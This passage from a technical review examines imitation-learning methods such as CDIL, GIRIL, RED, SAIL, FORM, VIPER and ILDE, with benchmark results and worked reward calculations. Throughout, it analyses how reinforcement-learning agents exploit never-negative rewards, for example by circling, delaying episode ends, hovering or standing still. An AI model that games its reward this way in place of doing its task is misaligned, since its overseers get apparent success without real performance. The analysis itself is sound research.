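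The account is also an inference, and it fits some games better than others. The recorded life in Breakout scored 305 points, compared with the expert's average of 346, and the one in Space Invaders covered 697 of the 750 steps in a full game, so these recordings leave out little of the expert's game. In these two games, CDIL and GIRIL may have earned their reward from unusual movements and patterns within the familiar part of the game, or from staying alive.

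### Rewards that teach survival

As with the Mario agent, a reward that is never negative can teach an agent to stay alive, no matter what the model has learned. Researchers call this survival bias and had studied it in GAIL before CDIL and GIRIL appeared.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) illustrates the problem using a task with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead return from the middle to the start, then go through the middle again to the goal.

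A common form of GAIL's reward is

r = −log(1 − D)

where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. The expert never walks back to the start, so that step earns about 0. Going to the middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so an ideal classifier gives it a D of ½ and a reward of 0.69. Going to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The agent earns more by delaying.

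Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how little it takes for delay to win. They imagine a perfect classifier that pays R for each step that matches the expert and 0 for any other. An agent that is one step from the goal can finish and earn R. Or it can alternate forever between a wrong step and a right one, which earns

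γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is more than R when γ is above about 0.618. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, delaying is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

A prediction-error reward can make delay even more attractive. In the task with three states, GAIL gives almost no reward for walking back to the start, because the expert never did it. CDIL's frozen model was never trained on that step, so CDIL would probably reward it more than either of the expert's steps.

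When the task rewards survival, the bias helps the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad position. They used an untrained GAIL classifier that gave every input a D of 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning.

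The same form of reward failed on tasks where speed mattered. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, and the agent could not learn this from 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of setting it to zero by default.

Making every reward negative causes the opposite problem, which Jena and colleagues call termination bias. The agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible. This helps if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. In their simplest grid worlds, agents with a negative reward learned the task even when the classifier gave 0.5 for everything. When touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode, agents with a negative reward learned worse behaviour. Jena and colleagues recommend rewards that can be either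 positive or negative, so that extra steps unlike the expert's lower the agent's total reward.

### Pendulums and lost lives

Survival bias matters most for the other tasks Yu and colleagues tested GIRIL on. In InvertedPendulum, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and InvertedDoublePendulum adds a second pole on top of the first. The agents had one recording of 1,000 steps for each task. Both tasks mostly reward the agent for keeping the pole upright, and the episode ends when it falls.

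A frozen prediction model would reward an agent for keeping the pole up. Recorded steps bring a small reward, unfamiliar steps bring a larger one, and a fall ends both. The agent might get the most reward by making the pole wobble in ways the expert never did without letting it fall. Its task score would be nearly the same as if it had balanced the pole as the expert did, so a high score on these tasks is very weak evidence of imitation.

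The developers of imitation, a software library for imitation learning, give the same warning about CartPole, a similar task. They write that an algorithm can solve it by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative. They recommend testing imitation methods only on episodes of fixed length, and by default their library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL on episodes that vary in length.

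How far this applies to the Atari results depends on whether losing a life ended an episode during training. Yu and colleagues don't state how they handled the ends of episodes. Commonly used code, described in Digideep's *atari wrappers*, reports the end of an episode after every lost life but restarts the game only when all the lives are gone. With this code, each lost life would cut off all future reward, so any positive reward would strongly discourage dying. Burda and colleagues pointed out that this incentive alone could produce a high score in Breakout.

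The agent has less incentive to survive if the return continues after a death. Standardising the reward could also change the bias towards survival. Dividing the rewards by a measure of their spread keeps them all positive, but also subtracting their average would make the smallest ones negative. The agent would then lose reward for each step that closely resembled the expert's, and could have a reason to end an episode that had become too predictable.

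Survival bias probably can't explain all the Atari results. CDIL and GIRIL both use squared errors, yet their scores differ by a third or more in Space Invaders and Q\*bert. This suggests the pattern of the errors matters as well as their sign, although with five runs per method, the differences could be due to chance. In the 2025 follow-up, GIRIL's Q\*bert scores had a standard deviation larger than their average.

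### Did the recordings matter?

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods with recordings of full games. In Breakout and Space Invaders, neither CDIL nor GIRIL clearly benefited from ten recordings instead of one. In Breakout, GIRIL scored 413.9 with one full game and 415.0 with ten, both slightly lower than the 426.9 it scored with a recording of a single life.

The lack of improvement with more examples might suggest that the agents weren't learning the expert's intention, but there are other possible explanations. One game of Breakout may already contain everything the model needs to learn about the ball and the paddle, so nine more would add nothing. More recordings should also lower the model's errors in more parts of the game, which would change where the agent can find reward. The result shows that these methods needed little expert data in these two games, but it doesn't show whether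 they needed any.

In Seaquest, however, CDIL scored 898 points, almost 12 times the score of random play. In the study by Matusch and colleagues, an ordinary ICM agent with no demonstrations and no task reward barely did better than random play in the same game. Something in CDIL's setup therefore seems to have helped, possibly the recording, the frozen model or the handling of lost lives. A proper comparison is still needed, because the two studies measured performance differently and the ICM figure comes from a single agent.

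The comparison with cloning and GAIL doesn't settle the matter either. All the methods had the same recordings, and CDIL and GIRIL, which reward departures from the recording, did much better than cloning and GAIL, which copy it. This could mean that the recording was too short to copy and most of the improvement came from exploration, or that CDIL and GIRIL learned more from the recording than the others did.

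The most direct test of whether the expert's skill matters would be to replace the demonstration with a recording of an agent pressing random buttons for the same number of steps. The researchers could train ICM or GIRIL's model on that recording, then freeze it and leave everything else unchanged. If an agent trained with the resulting reward scored just as well, the expert's skill would have contributed nothing. If it scored much worse, the expert's recording must have added something, perhaps by covering more of the game than random play can reach.

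The published comparisons also don't include an ordinary curious agent trained under the same conditions, with no recording and a model that keeps learning. The experiments by Burda and colleagues come closest, and they also used PPO. But their agents played without an end-of-episode signal, and their training setup differed in other ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable with CDIL's. Running both kinds of agent for 50 million steps, with lost lives treated the same way, would show the combined effect of the recording and the freezing. Also testing an agent with a frozen model trained on random play would help separate their effects.

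A constant reward of 1 per step would be an even simpler control, like the untrained classifier in Hopper. If an agent trained on this reward scored any points, they would come from survival alone. Survival might account for most of the score in Breakout but very little in Q\*bert, where a player could perhaps stay alive by hopping between the same few cubes.

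## The same prediction error with its sign reversed

CDIL rewards an agent for steps that a frozen model predicts badly. Random expert distillation (RED), which Wang and colleagues published a year earlier, instead uses a familiarity reward, which is highest for steps on which a model trained on the expert's data makes almost no error. The agent therefore gets more reward by behaving as the expert did.

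### How RED computes a reward

RED uses the two networks of RND, the novelty bonus from Montezuma's Revenge, but f̂ learns to copy the fixed random network f only on the expert's recorded pairs of state and action. Training then stops, and the reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) = exp(−σ ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²)

An error of 0 gives a reward of 1, and large errors give rewards close to 0. The positive number σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Wang and colleagues choose σ so that most of the expert's steps have rewards close to 1.

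They justify this reward using a policy's support, the set of all state-action pairs the policy can produce. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state, and there are only a few actions to choose from. If the agent gets 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, it will eventually find the right action in every state by chance. Reinforcement learning then makes those actions more likely until the agent copies the expert exactly.

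This wouldn't work for a steering wheel, because the agent would almost never choose the expert's exact angle and would get 0 for any other. RED's reward falls gradually, so the agent still gets some reward for an angle close to the expert's. RED also has to estimate the support from a limited number of recordings. On inputs outside those recordings, f̂ might match one of f's random outputs by luck, so f has many outputs and RED adds up the errors on all of them.

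The argument is weaker for an expert who acts partly at random. Such an expert might eventually take every action in every state, so with unlimited data the reward would be the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues reply that with so much data, behavioural cloning should work anyway.

### The corridor with the sign reversed

Suppose RED's errors in the corridor are the same as CDIL's, 0.01 on the expert's path and 0.5 off it. With σ = 5, a step on the path earns exp(−0.05) = 0.951 and a step off it earns exp(−2.5) = 0.082. The table compares the total undiscounted rewards.

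| Behaviour | CDIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps along the expert's path | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Ten steps off the path | 5 | 0.8 |
| 100 steps in circles among familiar states | 1 | 95 |

Both columns come from the same errors, which measure only how much a step differs from the expert's data. The sign the designers choose determines whether the agent is rewarded for doing what the expert did or for doing something else. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) applies the same reversal to learning from stored data, training RND on an expert's transitions and using the error to penalise departures from them.

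The last row shows how RED can fail. Suppose the expert's ten steps lead to a door that ends the episode. An agent that follows the expert collects a total reward of 9.5, while one that circles among familiar states for 100 steps collects 95 and never reaches the door.

In a straight corridor, there may be no familiar loop, because the expert never walked back. The agent can still alternate a familiar step forward with an unfamiliar step back, which earns 1.03 per pair, or about 52 in 100 steps. RED scores each step separately, regardless of how often the agent has already taken it. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 52, compared with 9.1 for following the expert to the door. This is survival bias again, since RED's reward is never negative.

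RED also gives the agent no reason to do better than the expert. If the expert took a detour, the steps along it are the familiar ones, so a shortcut earns less reward. An agent may still beat the expert's score by being more consistent, but the reward doesn't encourage it to look for a better strategy.

### Robots and a car

Wang and colleagues first tested RED on five simulated robots, with four complete recordings for each. RED scored slightly higher than GAIL on Hopper (3,626 to 3,614) and also did better on Reacher and Ant. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, RED averaged less than GAIL (4,481 to 4,878), but its standard deviation was 21, compared with GAIL's 2,848. RED did clearly worse on HalfCheetah (3,072 to 4,516).

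For HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy pretrained with behavioural cloning, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward gives the agent more incentive to explore.

They then used a single recording of a person driving down a straight track with obstacles. For this task they added a penalty for episodes that end far from the expert's data. If the reward on the last step is below a set fraction of the expert's average reward, the agent loses an amount proportional to that average. A crash would trigger the penalty, because the expert never crashed.

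RED's cars drove an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485, and the best run finished the track. Behavioural cloning averaged 1,033 and GAIL 795. GAIL's cars often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the classifier changed, and a fixed reward prevents this problem. A reward based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, averaged 4,378, so the random network may not be essential. But only RED and the autoencoder had the extra penalty, which could account for part of their lead.

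*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) compared RED with other methods on four simulated robots. RED had a higher average score than GAIL on two robots and a lower one on the other two. GMMIL, which matches statistics of the agent's behaviour to the expert's, did best overall.

### Multiplying two imitation rewards

RED does much worse when the recordings have gaps. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept only every twentieth step of each recording, which left 200 state-action pairs for most robots. They also tested a combined method, SAIL, which multiplies RED's reward by one from GAIL:

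reward = exp(−σ × RED's error) × D

As before, D is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. The table shows the average score of each method's best policy out of five training runs. The GAIL column is for a version that uses D itself as the reward, as SAIL does.

| Robot | Expert | RED | GAIL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,778 | 1,056 | 3,811 | 3,812 |
| Reacher | −3.7 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
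| HalfCheetah | 4,160 | −0.2 | 4,510 | 4,632 |
| Walker2d | 5,506 | 2,373 | 5,388 | 5,439 |
| Ant | 4,821 | 1,006 | 3,413 | 4,176 |
| Humanoid | 10,413 | 6,012 | 10,133 | 10,590 |

RED's score of 1,056 on Hopper is close to the roughly 1,000 that Kostrikov and colleagues got from an untrained classifier, whose constant reward taught the agent only to stay upright. With so little data, RED may have taught its agent little more than that. RED scored almost exactly zero on HalfCheetah, where staying upright isn't enough because episodes don't end early and the score depends on running forwards.

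In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) warn that survival bias can inflate scores on this family of benchmarks, where a fall can end the episode. RED's scores on complete recordings of Hopper and Walker2d are therefore weaker evidence of imitation than they appear, although they are too high for an agent that only stands still.

SAIL's advantage comes partly from GAIL's classifier, whose output depends on how often the agent does something. If a step makes up a tenth of the expert's behaviour but half of the agent's, an ideal classifier gives it a D of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. A familiar loop therefore becomes less rewarding as the agent repeats it. RED's factor lowers the reward in places where the classifier has seen no expert data and may be unreliable. In preliminary experiments, adding the two rewards worked noticeably worse than multiplying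 them. One mistakenly high reward can keep a sum high even when the other is low enough to make the product small.

The clearest test of circling used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A human expert recorded ten games and averaged 254 points in the normal game. When only a successful landing ended the episode, two versions of GAIL averaged −7 and 4 points, while the corresponding versions of SAIL averaged 261 and 252. When only the time limit ended the episode, GAIL's spacecraft sometimes hovered at the goal instead of landing. RED on its own scored 14 in the normal game and −39 when only the time limit ended the episode.

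After landing, the expert did nothing. RED and GAIL each rewarded doing nothing only slightly more than other actions, but SAIL's reward for it was clearly higher. SAIL multiplies the other two rewards, which strengthens a preference they share. If both methods gave 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.7 for firing an engine, the products would be 0.81 and 0.49. This only partly fixes the problem, because SAIL's agents still switched between partly hovering and landing during training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a reward that is never negative.

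### Too far away to notice the expert

An agent that starts far from the expert's behaviour gets almost no guidance from RED. With σ at 5, the reward is 0.0000003 at an error of 3 and 0.00005 at an error of 2. Reducing the error from 3 to 2 brings the agent closer to the expert, but the reward increases too little for the agent to learn from it.

A smaller σ would make the reward less flat far from the expert, but it would also shrink the differences in reward close to the expert. At σ = 0.1, a step on the corridor's path earns 0.999 and a step off it earns 0.951. *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) reports that the original RED used a different scaling constant for each task, from 250 to 250,000.

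Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, add a second predictor that trains on the agent's own steps. Their method, CDRED, compares both predictors with the same set of random networks. Leaving out a small correction for how often each step has occurred, the reward in their experiments was

reward = −0.8 × σ × (error of the expert's predictor) + 0.2 × σ × (error of the agent's predictor)

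The first part of the formula rewards familiarity to the expert and the second rewards novelty to the agent, so prediction error appears with both signs. The formula also has no exponential, so the reward keeps changing even at large distances. In the corridor with σ at 5, suppose the second predictor has an error of 0.5 on steps that are new to the agent and 0.01 on steps it has learned. As the steps become familiar, the reward for one of the expert's steps falls from 0.46 to −0.03, and the reward for a step off the path falls from −1.5 to −1.99. The agent therefore soon stops gaining reward by repeating a loop.

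Given 100 recordings for each of six robot-arm tasks, CDRED succeeded in 81 to 99 per cent of attempts. Its lead over the best competing method ranged from 8 percentage points for scoring a goal to 58 for pulling an object with a stick. On two tasks, it reached expert-level performance with five recordings. Without the second predictor, agents learned more slowly in simple tasks and did worse in complex ones.

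These results depend on CDRED's world model as well as its second predictor. CDRED computes its errors on the world model's compressed description of each state. When Li and colleagues used the raw observations instead, the method failed completely on high-dimensional tasks. SAIL, which had no world model, also failed to learn one of those tasks in their comparison.

Blondé and colleagues keep a single predictor but train it on both kinds of data. They argue that RED learns too little because it sees only the expert's steps and finishes training before the agent begins. Their method, Noise-Guided Transport, lowers the copying error on the expert's steps and raises it on the agent's by minimising

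loss = average error on expert steps − average error on agent steps

The reward is again close to 1 for small errors and close to 0 for large ones. This makes the predictor work much like GAIL's classifier, but the fixed random network limits how far the predictor's outputs drift. Blondé and colleagues also restrict how sharply the networks' outputs can change, and training collapsed without this restriction. The method reproduced a simulated humanoid's gait from as few as 20 recorded steps. It did better than RED, although the version of RED they tested scaled its rewards automatically instead of using a constant tuned for each task.

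SAIL, CDRED and Noise-Guided Transport all replace RED's fixed reward with one that also uses information about the agent's own behaviour, so the reward changes as the agent learns.

### Rewarding what a model of the expert considers likely

Some predictive models output probabilities instead of a single guess. An agent can then receive the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model predicts a bell curve with a fixed variance v, this reward is

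log p = −(squared prediction error) / 2v + constant

A likelihood reward of this kind is a curiosity reward with its sign reversed, apart from scaling and a constant.

Maximising likelihood differs from imitating, however. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A typical run of 1,000 tosses has about 600 heads, but the single most likely sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which practically never happens.

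Suppose an agent can choose the result of each toss and its task is to imitate this coin. The reward is log 0.6 = −0.51 for heads and log 0.4 = −0.92 for tails. An agent that reproduces the 60–40 mixture averages −0.67 per toss, which is less than the −0.51 it would get by always choosing heads, even though the mixture is the better imitation.

Jaegle and colleagues had already dealt with this problem in their future observation reward model (FORM). It uses one model of the expert's observations, trained in advance, and another of the agent's, which keeps training along with the policy. Neither model needs to know which actions produced the observations. With x for the current observation and x′ for the next, the reward is

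reward = log p_expert(x′ | x) − log p_agent(x′ | x)

If an agent always chooses heads, its own model learns to give heads a probability of 1, and its reward is log 0.6 − log 1 = −0.51 per toss. If an agent reproduces the mixture, the two models give the same probabilities and the reward is 0, so the better imitator now gets the higher reward. On average, the total reward is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's observation sequences and the expert's, so it is highest when the two distributions match.

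The second model also penalizes circling. If the expert turned back at a junction one time in ten, an agent that always turns back gets a reward of log 0.1 − log 1 = −2.3 each time. Randomness that both the expert and the agent encounter cancels out. Under a likelihood reward alone, a screen with two equally likely pictures lowers the reward by 0.69 per step, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even if the expert walked past it, which is the reverse of the noisy-TV problem. With FORM, both models assign each picture a probability of 0.5, so the difference is 0.

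Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 control tasks with 1,000 recordings each. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so agents gained nothing by staying alive. FORM did about as well as carefully regularised versions of GAIL that also learn without the expert's actions. It scored 942 on a running task for a two-legged robot, where the expert scored 952, but 705 on Humanoid Stand, where the best version of GAIL scored 864.

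FORM's performance held up when the researchers added irrelevant information to the observations, while that of a regularised GAIL dropped significantly. They attached a pattern of eight binary digits to every observation and kept it constant throughout each episode. The expert's recordings contained only ten different patterns, but the agent could encounter any pattern. GAIL's classifier can use an unfamiliar pattern to tell the agent from the expert, however well the agent behaves. FORM's models predict how observations change, and the pattern stays the same within an episode.

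FORM's main practical weakness is that a model of the expert can fit the expert's data well and still not lead to good imitation. Jaegle and colleagues could judge a model only by training an agent with it.

### Agents that stand still

Escontrela and colleagues applied likelihood rewards to video. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, freezes it, and rewards an agent for frames to which the model assigns high probability. In tests on 28 tasks, VIPER's agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task reward in Atari games and simulated control tasks, and better than them on robot-arm tasks, where the task reward was very sparse.

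The model also learned details unrelated to good play. The opponent never scored in the expert's Pong videos, so when an opponent scored against the agent, the unfamiliar scoreboard made the reward noisier and the agent played more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made its play more stable.

A more basic problem arose with the robot arms because consecutive frames of the expert's videos were nearly identical. The model therefore gave a high probability to a scene in which nothing moved. Agents trained on this reward rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using only every fourth frame, which made the expert's movements larger from one frame to the next.

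Escontrela and colleagues also reversed the reward of an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, which normally rewards an agent for observations whose compressed descriptions are hard to predict. They trained a version of its model on expert videos and put a minus sign in front of the reward. The agents often ended up in a stationary pose, which could earn a high familiarity reward because the model predicted it well.

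VIPER's full reward includes a novelty bonus to counteract this tendency. In the control tasks, the bonus depended on how much several models' predictions of what would happen next differed. Without the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as the researchers increased the bonus's weight until it equalled the likelihood reward's weight.

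## Curiosity added to an imitation reward

VIPER needs a novelty bonus because an agent rewarded only for familiarity may stand still. GIRIL has the opposite problem, since nothing in its reward encourages the agent to behave like the expert. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues combine GIRIL's curiosity reward with an imitation reward in a method called imitation learning with double exploration (ILDE). They also test ILDE with parts of the reward removed, which helps to separate the effects of imitation and curiosity on the agents' behavior.

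### Three rewards in one sum

ILDE's agent learns with PPO, and its reward at each step is

reward = −log(1 − D) + λ ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² + log(1 + d)

- **Imitation:** D is the probability, according to VAIL's classifier, that the step came from the expert.
- **Curiosity:** The squared error comes from GIRIL's frozen model. λ is the weight of this term, and the main experiments used 10.
- **Batch bonus:** d is the distance between the current state and a near neighbour among the 4,096 states in the agent's latest batch of experience.

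The curiosity reward measures novelty against the expert's recording, while the batch bonus measures it against the agent's own recent behaviour. An agent that circles in an unfamiliar side room keeps its full curiosity reward, but it loses the batch bonus as the batch fills with nearly identical states and d approaches 0. The batch bonus therefore encourages the agent to visit more varied states. But none of the three terms can be negative, so their sum could also reward an agent just for staying alive.

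### Why the best policy differs from the expert's

In the theoretical version of ILDE, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

minimise over π, maximise over r: J(expert, r) − J(π, r) − λ × Int(π)

J(π, r) is the expected total reward of π under a reward function r. The maximisation picks the r that most favours the expert, so the first two terms measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from the expert's. Int(π) is the frozen model's expected total prediction error under π.

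Without Int(π), the best policy is the expert's own, because the difference is zero. With Int(π), the agent may do better with a policy that differs somewhat from the expert's but produces more prediction error.

Suppose the expert walks down a corridor, and r can give any step a value between −1 and 1. The r that most favours the expert gives 1 to the expert's steps and −1 to all others, so each step the policy takes off the path adds 2 to the difference between the expert's reward and its own. If the model's error is 0.01 on the path and 0.5 off it, the same step adds 0.49λ to the curiosity term. The policy therefore does better by leaving the path when λ is above about 4.1. If a side door had a larger error behind it, going through it would be better even at a smaller λ, so the best policy may follow the expert in some places and leave the path in others.

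Zhao and colleagues want this difference because they expect it to help the agent outperform the expert. They describe the curiosity term as rewarding "benign deviations" from the recording. But the formula gives an unfamiliar step the same reward for the same prediction error, whether the step leads to a bonus level or a crash.

### What the regret theorem covers

Regret measures how much worse the agent's policies do on this objective than the best policy, added up over T episodes of training. Zhao and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ILDE has a total regret of at most about

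H^(8/3) × C^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + εT

leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, C measures how complicated the functions are that the agent has to learn, and ε limits how far the recordings can misrepresent the expert's average reward.

Dividing by T gives the regret per episode. The first part shrinks as training continues, halving when the number of episodes grows eightfold. The second part stays at ε however long the agent trains, so only better recordings or more of them can reduce it. If the only recording is a fragment of a single game, ε could be large.

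The theorem is the first guarantee of its kind for imitation learning with nonlinear functions, but it compares the agent with the best policy for the combined objective. That policy could have a low game score if seeking novelty conflicts with doing the task.

The bound also requires many episodes. The number needed to reduce the average error to e grows with H⁸/e³. For episodes of H = 100 steps and an error of 10, that factor alone is 10¹³.

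The theorem doesn't directly apply to the version that played Atari, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The idealised algorithm updates the policy differently, uses a different exploration bonus, and assumes that the reward's training problem is convex, meaning it has no misleading local optima. Neural network classifiers generally don't satisfy this assumption.

### Six games and a tenth of a life

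For the Atari tests, the researchers recorded a PPO expert until it lost its first life, then gave the agents only a tenth of the recording. This left about 200 steps in Demon Attack, 26 in Battle Zone and 12 in Star Gunner. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with ten random seeds per method.

The table gives the average scores. The last row divides each score by the expert's and averages the results over the six games.

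| Game | Expert | Imitation only (VAIL) | Imitation + batch bonus | GIRIL | GIRIL + imitation | GIRIL + batch bonus | ILDE (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 3,233 | 8,524 | 8,521 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 143 | 72,381 | 78,513 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 5,412 | 25,203 | 18,179 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q\*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 10,849 | 76,491 | 26,900 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
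| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 857 | 20,935 | 16,715 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 764 | 542 | 478 | 16,526 | 25,361 |
| Average relative to expert | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 4.87 | 3.50 | 4.71 | 5.33 |

ILDE beat the expert's average in all six games, but its scores varied widely between runs. The standard deviations in Q\*bert (75,310) and Star Gunner (38,557) were larger than ILDE's average scores in those games, so its lead of about 2,900 points over the expert in Star Gunner could easily be due to chance.

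Star Gunner is also the game where GIRIL failed most clearly, scoring 542 points, about 2 per cent of the expert's score. Adding the batch bonus raised the average to 16,526, but the bonus had almost no effect without GIRIL's curiosity reward. GIRIL's model had only about 12 recorded steps to learn from, so nearly the whole game should be unfamiliar to it, and the curiosity reward may do little to guide the agent about where to go. The batch bonus could help by pushing the agent to try more of the game.

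### Most of the gain comes from novelty

ILDE averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. Removing the curiosity reward cut that average to 0.64 times the expert's score, while removing the imitation reward cut it only to 4.71 times. The imitation reward therefore contributed little to the score, and even that contribution is uncertain.

In Beam Rider, the average score was the same with and without the imitation reward, and in Krull it was higher without it. The imitation reward seems to have added the most points in Q\*bert (about 16,000) and Battle Zone (about 15,000), but the standard deviations were above 68,000 and 22,000. The median of the six ratios, which gives Q\*bert less weight than the average does, is 4.8 for ILDE and 5.1 for the version without the imitation reward. The version without it also overtook the expert slightly sooner on average.

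Adding the imitation reward to GIRIL without the batch bonus lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. Almost all of that drop comes from one of the six games, Q\*bert.

Survival alone can't explain these results, because the imitation reward and the batch bonus are also never negative, yet together they produced a score below the expert's. GIRIL's prediction errors must have added something more specific, although the experiment doesn't show what.

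The version without the imitation reward still used the recording, because GIRIL's model trained on it. A test with noisy recordings comes closer to showing whether the expert's skill mattered. Zhao and colleagues recorded the expert playing Beam Rider while sometimes replacing its actions with random ones. ILDE scored 11,453 with the clean recording and 10,735 when half of the actions were random. At lower noise levels, its scores ranged from 8,893 to 12,353, with no clear trend.

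The researchers see this as evidence that ILDE is robust to imperfect recordings. It also suggests that an agent can beat this expert without learning much from the expert's skill. A recording of purely random play would be a stronger test, since half of the actions in this one were the expert's.

The comparison also depends on λ, the weight on the curiosity reward, which Zhao and colleagues set to 10 without tuning. In Beam Rider, ILDE scored 3,233 without the curiosity reward, 12,600 with λ at 2, 11,947 at 5 and 8,973 at 20. A small curiosity reward was therefore enough to raise the score, and larger ones helped less. With λ at 10, the curiosity reward may have outweighed the imitation reward. The researchers didn't test whether the imitation reward matters more with λ at 2.

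### Robots and the stated limitation

The gains were smaller on simulated robots. Each agent had four recordings and trained for 10 million steps, again with ten seeds.

| Task | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −499 | −60 | −51 |
| Hopper | 1,264 | 1,447 | 1,878 |
| Walker2d | 879 | 997 | 998 |
| HumanoidStandup | 52,635 | 76,134 | 77,887 |

ILDE scored 30 per cent higher than GIRIL on the hopping robot, Hopper, but only one point higher on the walking robot, Walker2d. Its Hopper score is still less than twice the roughly 1,000 that an untrained classifier achieved in the experiments on survival bias.

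Zhao and colleagues suggest that curiosity works better in the games because their scores are more closely aligned with seeking novelty. They list as a limitation that ILDE assumes the task rewards novelty, and that it beats the expert partly for this reason. They also warn that curiosity may lead the agent to optimise an objective that the demonstrations don't imply. The 2020 paper on GIRIL was less cautious and said that the method gives an agent the demonstrator's intention.

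The assumption would fail for a robot that has to repeat one precise movement all day. A well-trained model predicts that movement best, so the correct behaviour would earn the smallest curiosity reward. The imitation reward would have to outweigh the extra curiosity reward that other movements would earn.

### Keeping curiosity small beside a task reward

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, also add up an imitation reward and a curiosity reward, but their agent receives the task reward as well:

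reward = task reward + λ_d log D + λ_c × curiosity

The curiosity reward is ICM's prediction error, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. ICM's model keeps training. The reward's weight, λ_c, is small, at 0.001 in one environment and 0.0001 in the other two.

The tasks are grid worlds in which the agent must reach a goal. In one, it must first fetch a key, and in another, it must get through four rooms. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. With these weights, the curiosity reward totals less than 0.2 even over the longest possible episode, so an agent that knows a short route earns far more by taking it than by exploring until time runs out.

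The imitation reward also discourages delay, because log D is never positive. If the classifier gives a step a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about seven times the largest possible curiosity reward for that step. ILDE's imitation reward, by contrast, is always positive.

Each agent had one demonstration. In the four-room maze, Chen and Xu's agent began to converge after about 300 rounds of training and had an average return of 0.963. Plain PPO hadn't converged after 460 rounds and averaged 0.293. Agents without the imitation reward did worse in all three environments. But Chen and Xu didn't test the method without curiosity, so the benefit could have come mainly from the demonstration.

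They did test whether the agent copied the expert's particular behaviour, by training separate agents on two different demonstrations in the empty grid. On the first, the classifier gave the agent's steps an average probability of 0.859, compared with 0.910 for the expert and 0.137 for PPO. On the second, the figures were 0.550, 0.586 and 0.156. This is better evidence of imitation than a high score, since many routes lead to the same goal. But the agent was trained to satisfy the same classifier, so an independent measure of similarity would have been more convincing.

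### Learning a way of exploring

Demonstrations can also show an agent how to explore. *Show me the Way* (Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues, 2020) learns an exploration bonus from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator that was still searching for the solution. The method assumes that the task reward is known and that the bonus accounts for whatever else the demonstrator seems to want.

First, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from everything it has done so far. The method treats the network's score for each action, Q, as if it were the return that the demonstrator expected. It can then calculate the bonus that would justify the choice:

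bonus = Q(now) − γ × Q(next) − task reward

Suppose the score is 10 now and 9 at the next step, γ is 0.99, and the action carries a 1-point penalty. The bonus is 10 − 8.91 + 1 = 2.09. A second network learns to predict these bonuses and gives a low value to actions the demonstrator didn't take. Because this network receives the history as well as the current state, it can reward the first attempt to open a door but not the second.

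The test environment is a small grid with five keys and five doors, where only one key works and it opens only one door. Using the right pair earns 100 points, waiting scores 0, and every other action loses 1 point. The demonstrator was a program that tried the pairs in a fixed order. After training on 200 grids, the learned bonus favoured the same order on new grids. The bonus was also smaller for an agent that dropped its key on the way to a door or tried to pick things up where there was no key.

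Count-based novelty and RND rewarded these variants about equally. RND rewarded random behaviour more than the demonstrator's, possibly because the demonstrator had to return to the same key for each new door.

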